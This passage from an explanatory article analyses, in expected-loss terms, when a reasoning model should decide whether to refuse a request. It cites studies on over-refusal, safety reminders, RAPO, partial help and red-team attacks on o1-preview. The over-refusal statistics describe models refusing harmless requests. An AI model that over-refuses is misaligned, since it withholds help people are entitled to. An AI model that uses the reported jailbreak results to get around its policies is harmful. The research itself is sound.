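Now suppose the model can first run a check, such as rereading the request for signs of who owns the phone. The check gives the right verdict on 90% of harmful requests and 90% of benign ones. If the model follows it, the remaining errors cost

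- 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.30 for harmful requests that pass the check
- 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07 for benign requests that fail it.

The total is 0.37, so the check is worth up to 0.33 in time and computing.

A check that detects only half of harmful requests, again with 10% false alarms, has no value because the model would refuse whatever the result. A request that passes the check still has a 19% chance of being harmful, and with these penalties, refusing is better whenever that chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. With 10% false alarms, a check has to catch more than 79% of harmful requests to change the decision.

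The value also depends on the model's initial uncertainty. The 90% check is useful only if the initial probability of harm is between about 1% and 47%. Its value is highest, about 0.73, when that probability is 9%, where refusing and complying have the same expected loss.

Weak checks can be worth running together even when one alone is not. If each check catches half of harmful requests, running one or two doesn't lower the expected loss. But if a model runs three independent checks and complies only when all three find nothing, the expected loss falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A rule that looks only one check ahead would never start. The Bayesian version of Wald's test avoids this because it takes into account all the checks and decisions that could follow. Sentences in a chain of thought are far from independent, though, so a model may need many more than three to get the same benefit.

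### When to decide early

The case for committing early is strongest when the request is clear. If a model is 99% sure that a request is harmful, or 99.9% sure that it is benign, the 90% check can't change its decision. Most ordinary requests are presumably this clear, so deliberating about whether to refuse them is wasted effort.

Another reason is that thinking can make a decision worse. The calculation above assumes that the model knows how reliable its check is. Suppose the model believes its check catches 90% of harmful requests, but the user has written the request to mislead it, and the check catches only half. Following the check then leads to an average loss of 1.57, more than twice the loss from refusing without thinking. Models can also make this kind of error when the user isn't trying to mislead them, as when models in Yong and Bach's study invented a benign purpose for a harmful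 request.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made several small open models harder to attack when the reasoning was hidden, but consistently easier to attack when attackers could access the intermediate steps.

### Users who cannot wait

Some users need an answer quickly. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez et al., 2026) combined ten algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation, from sitting in a loud airport to falling with a failed parachute. In the most urgent cases, the right response is to drop the algebra and deal with the emergency. Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, declined to do the algebra in up to about 80% of these cases, while Qwen3-32B almost never declined. Reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer.

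The delay is probably the smaller problem, since a model that never mentions the emergency would be no more useful if it answered in one second. The study also counts any response with a boxed mathematical answer as a failure to decline, so a model that tells the user to call an ambulance before solving the equation scores the same as one that ignores the danger. It isn't clear that reasoning causes the neglect, because GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't write a chain of thought, is listed in the results as another model that ignored emergencies (the abstract lists GPT-5 nano instead). The benchmark tests whether models neglect an emergency, which is different from refusing a harmful request.

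Still, a 15-second delay matters when someone is asking how to get into a collapsed stranger's phone to call for help. Most phones can call emergency services from the lock screen. This is safe to tell anyone, so the model can say it immediately and think about the rest of the request later.

Deadlines can also discard the most valuable thinking. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample. With a 2.1-second deadline, on-time answers from the thinking mode gained about 0.05 over automatic rejection, while late ones would have gained about 0.25. Answers that used more than 400 tokens of thinking would have gained 0.53, but none arrived in time.

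This makes it misleading to report accuracy and speed separately. If a share t of answers arrives on time, multiplying t by the average gain of all answers overestimates the benefit by

t(1 − t)(gain of late answers − gain of on-time answers).

In an example from Barazandeh and colleagues, half the answers arrive on time. Those answers gain 0.05 each, and the late ones would have gained 0.35 each had they arrived on time. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average gain gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the system actually gains 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 because only on-time answers count.

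If a developer caps a model's reasoning and has it refuse whenever it reaches the cap, the model might refuse requests like the executor's, where the quick answer may be a refusal and the model needs longer to see why that is wrong. A generous cap avoids most of these refusals. Ri and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,384 tokens, and at most 0.88% of responses from the unmodified models reached the cap.

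### Does more reasoning make models safer?

A model has the most reason to keep thinking when a request's meaning takes work to find. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* The models refused nearly all harmful goals that were stated outright, but far fewer of those they had to infer from a long text. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap but did not close it. Benign requests can take the same work to understand, as when the only sign that a user is an executor is a remark about probate in the fourth paragraph.

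*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an early OpenAI test in which o1-preview and o1-mini used more compute on each answer while attackers tried to make them break rules. On tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text added, the attackers' success rate often fell towards zero as compute increased. In a few cases it rose first, because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

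They also had 40 people try to get o1-preview, run at five levels of effort, to violate its content policies. The testers needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the number did not rise steadily in between (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). Prompts that had worked at one level worked 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

On a set of questions about misuse, more computing made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Much of the information is useful for both good and bad purposes, and once an attacker removes the stated bad purpose, answering may not break the policy. They compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law: more time makes a better judge, but it can't fill gaps in the law. In drift-diffusion terms, waiting helps only when the evidence favors one decision, and the drift may be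 close to zero when a policy doesn't settle the case.

The benefit of more effort may also depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computing adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size don't explain the pattern.

These studies mainly measured successful attacks, so a model would have scored better just by becoming more cautious. When Ri and colleagues measured both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, longer reasoning mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. They left out benchmarks on which the models already refused nearly everything, so the prompts they used were harder to judge than most.

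Their sentence-by-sentence analysis gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that reasoning can change a refusal decision in the way it appears to, though in these models it seldom does. Only 15% to 34% of chains contained any change of stance, and most of those changes had no measurable effect on the answer. Of the changes that did have an effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

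### Rules between early and late

A model could form a provisional verdict from the request and reverse it only on strong evidence, rather than commit at the first token or stay undecided to the end. With the losses above, the model should comply once the probability of harm falls below 9%, which is −2.30 on the log-odds scale. The probability starts at 30%, or −0.85, so switching from refusal to help takes 1.46 units of evidence. The model would have to find considerations that are about four times as probable for a benign request as for a harmful one.

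The bar should be higher if the model's reasoning is less reliable than it seems. Suppose the developer counts each argument for helping at half its apparent strength, because the arguments repeat each other or rely on the user's claims. The model then needs 2.91 units, or considerations that seem about 18 times as probable for a benign request as for a harmful one. People judging moving dots also seem to use a separate bound for changing their minds. None of the refusal studies above tested such a rule.

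Bounds that fall with time suit a model with a cap on its reasoning. Because complying with a harmful request is a worse error than refusing a harmless one, the bounds should meet at a 9% probability of harm rather than 50%. A model that reached its cap with a 20% estimate of harm would then refuse. Mathematical proofs and experiments on people and monkeys support falling bounds, but the refusal studies above didn't test them, and using them would require a well-calibrated estimate of harm throughout the chain of reasoning.

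Developers can also choose, before the model begins, how much thinking to allow. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes routers that decide from the question alone whether the model should reason, fixed token budgets, and rules for stopping partway. The paper concerns reasoning in general. The closest equivalent for refusal is the training method that makes a model refuse harmful requests without a chain of thought and reason as usual about benign ones.

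#### A reminder at the right moment

Researchers have tested checks during and after reasoning. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeRemind, which inserts a sentence such as "Does this request involve potentially harmful content?" into the reasoning. SafeRemind measures entropy at the end of each line and inserts the reminder when entropy is low, meaning the model is nearly certain of its next word. The researchers take low entropy as a sign that the model is settling on a course.

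The table compares this with reminders at fixed places, using DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distillation.

| Where the reminder goes | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| In the reasoning, every time | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
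| In the reasoning, when entropy is low | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

A reminder in the answer acts as a final check and nearly eliminates unsafe answers. If harmful compliance is ten times as bad as over-refusal, the final check does better than the entropy-triggered reminder unless harmless requests that look harmful outnumber harmful ones by more than about 20 to one. Above about 25 to one, it is best to use no reminder. The main advantage of the entropy-triggered reminder is that it barely reduces the model's math ability.

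It is less clear that low entropy marks a commitment. Kim and colleagues found that entropy was lower before sentences in which a model questioned the request than before other sentences (1.30 against an average of 1.47). But entropy at a single token measures how predictable that token is, and a token can be predictable while refusal and compliance are both still possible. Kim and colleagues didn't resample from these points to see whether the outcome was fixed.

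When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, 68% of its answers to harmful requests were safe, compared with 90% when it was given prewritten reminders. Kim and colleagues found that the model's own reminders were often vague because the harmful request influenced them.

#### More thought for harder requests

Alternatively, a model can be trained to match the amount of safety reasoning to the difficulty of the request. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for giving simple requests a brief safety analysis and complicated ones a longer analysis. The paper argues from a simplified mathematical model that the amount of safety reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the number of distractions around a harmful goal. It also shows that a small Qwen model spent more of its reasoning on safety when it refused. On the hardest set of prompts, the share was 24.8%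 in refusals and 6.4% in harmful answers. This is weak evidence that the extra reasoning caused the refusals, because a model that is about to refuse is likely to write more about safety anyway.

In the RAPO paper's own tests, the method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts on one benchmark from 62.3% to 7.4%, while compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell only from 99.2% to 90.4%. Ri and colleagues tested both RAPO and SafeRemind on harder prompts and found much more over-refusal. They conclude that such methods mostly reduce one error by increasing the other.

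That conclusion may be too harsh for some models, because it requires that neither error rise. A fairer test is whether a method does better than extra caution alone. The last column of the table estimates the effect of extra caution alone. The estimate assumes that a model gives every request a harm score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. The original refusal rates determine the distance between the curves, which stays fixed when the threshold is lowered.

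| Model and method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmful refusals expected from caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeRemind | 6.0% → 11.0% | 13.1% → 19.2% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 6.0% → 35.0% | 13.1% → 65.3% | 52% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafeRemind | 21.2% → 44.9% | 29.4% → 67.5% | 55% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 21.2% → 49.9% | 29.4% → 82.3% | 60% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeRemind | 38.5% → 70.4% | 52.7% → 66.7% | 81% |
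| Phi-4-Reasoning, RAPO | 38.5% → 53.4% | 52.7% → 44.6% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SafeRemind | 44.9% → 49.2% | 73.5% → 78.7% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO | 44.9% → 67.5% | 73.5% → 56.0% | 89% |

By this estimate, RAPO helped Qwen3-8B and Olmo tell the two kinds of request apart but made Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B worse at it. This might be because Wei and colleagues designed the method for Qwen and DeepSeek models, and Ri and colleagues had to adapt it to the different reasoning formats of Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B. SafeRemind did better than caution alone only in Olmo and, by about two points, in GPT-OSS-20B.

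### Partial help

All of these rules assume that the model must either help or refuse, but it can often do something in between. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general where details could be dangerous, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The paper's motivating example is two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. The earlier o3 model answered one in full and refused the other because the second sounded more sinister.

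The training reward is

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it is unhelpful, and a clearly dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models trained alike except for the safety method and found that safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer without making answers to openly malicious ones less safe. They also report that the remaining failures were less severe and that the models were more helpful overall.

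Partial help changes the stopping problem by making an early decision less costly. For the phone request, partial help might mean describing the manufacturer's recovery process, which requires proof of ownership. Suppose it costs 0.2 if the request is benign, because the owner would have liked something quicker, and 0.5 if the request is harmful, because it might help a little. At a 0.3 probability of harm, partial help costs

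0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29.

Giving partial help at once has a lower expected loss than refusing at once (0.70) or running the 90% check and then choosing between full help and refusal (0.37). Running the check, then refusing if the request fails and giving partial help if it passes, lowers the expected loss further, to 0.21. But the check now reduces the loss by only 0.08, compared with 0.33 when full help and refusal were the only options. With these losses, partial help is the best immediate response whenever the probability of harm is between about 2% and 62%.

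Allowing partial help also changes what the model should think about. The model may be unable to tell from the text whether the person asking is an owner or a suspicious partner. It can more easily judge what a particular answer would enable someone to do, because it can examine the answer itself. More reasoning might therefore improve partial help more than it improves refusal, though Yuan and colleagues didn't vary reasoning effort to test this. Intent still matters when the user states it. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse a user who clearly states a harmful intent, even if the information itself would be allowed.

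The reward can encourage too much risk when the model is unsure what the policy allows. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, while a general answer has a helpfulness of 0.6 and is certain to be safe. The full answer earns more on average whenever its chance of being a serious violation is below one third. A developer who considers a violation ten times as bad as an unhelpful answer would want the model to give the full answer only when that chance is much lower.

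Extra reasoning alone doesn't reliably lead models to offer partial help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that turning on reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's bare refusals from 18% to 9% and raised the share that suggested something better to do from 48% to 61%. But across four pairs of models, with and without reasoning, the features of refusals differed by only two percentage points on average. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini would recognise that a reported bug didn't exist and leave the code alone. It did so 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, so models may need to know that an option is acceptable more than they need time to think of it.

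OpenAI's general guidance also requires a model to consider more than whether a request is harmful. The *Model Spec* (2025) says that models should be useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that follows this guidance has to work out which instructions apply and what the user needs, which could justify more thinking even about harmless requests.

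### Asking the user

Only a clarifying question brings in new evidence. Asking "Is this your own phone?" puts the model back in the inspector's position, where each observation depends on the true state of the world, although people can lie when they answer.

Suppose owners always answer truthfully, and 20% of people with a harmful purpose reveal it when asked. At an initial probability of harm of 0.3, asking the question doesn't help the model choose between full help and refusal, because it would still refuse after a reassuring answer. More than 77% of people with a harmful purpose would have to reveal it for a reassuring answer to change the model's decision.

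If the initial probability is 0.05, the model would otherwise help, with an expected loss of 0.50. The same question prevents a fifth of the harmful compliance, which reduces the expected loss by 0.10, minus the loss from making everyone else wait. A question that is easy to answer dishonestly is therefore more useful to a model inclined to help than to one inclined to refuse. The refusal studies above didn't test when models should ask.

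Questions also help the model give an honest user the right instructions. The owner who forgot the passcode and the executor both deserve help, but they need different instructions, and the model can't work out which of them is asking by reasoning longer.
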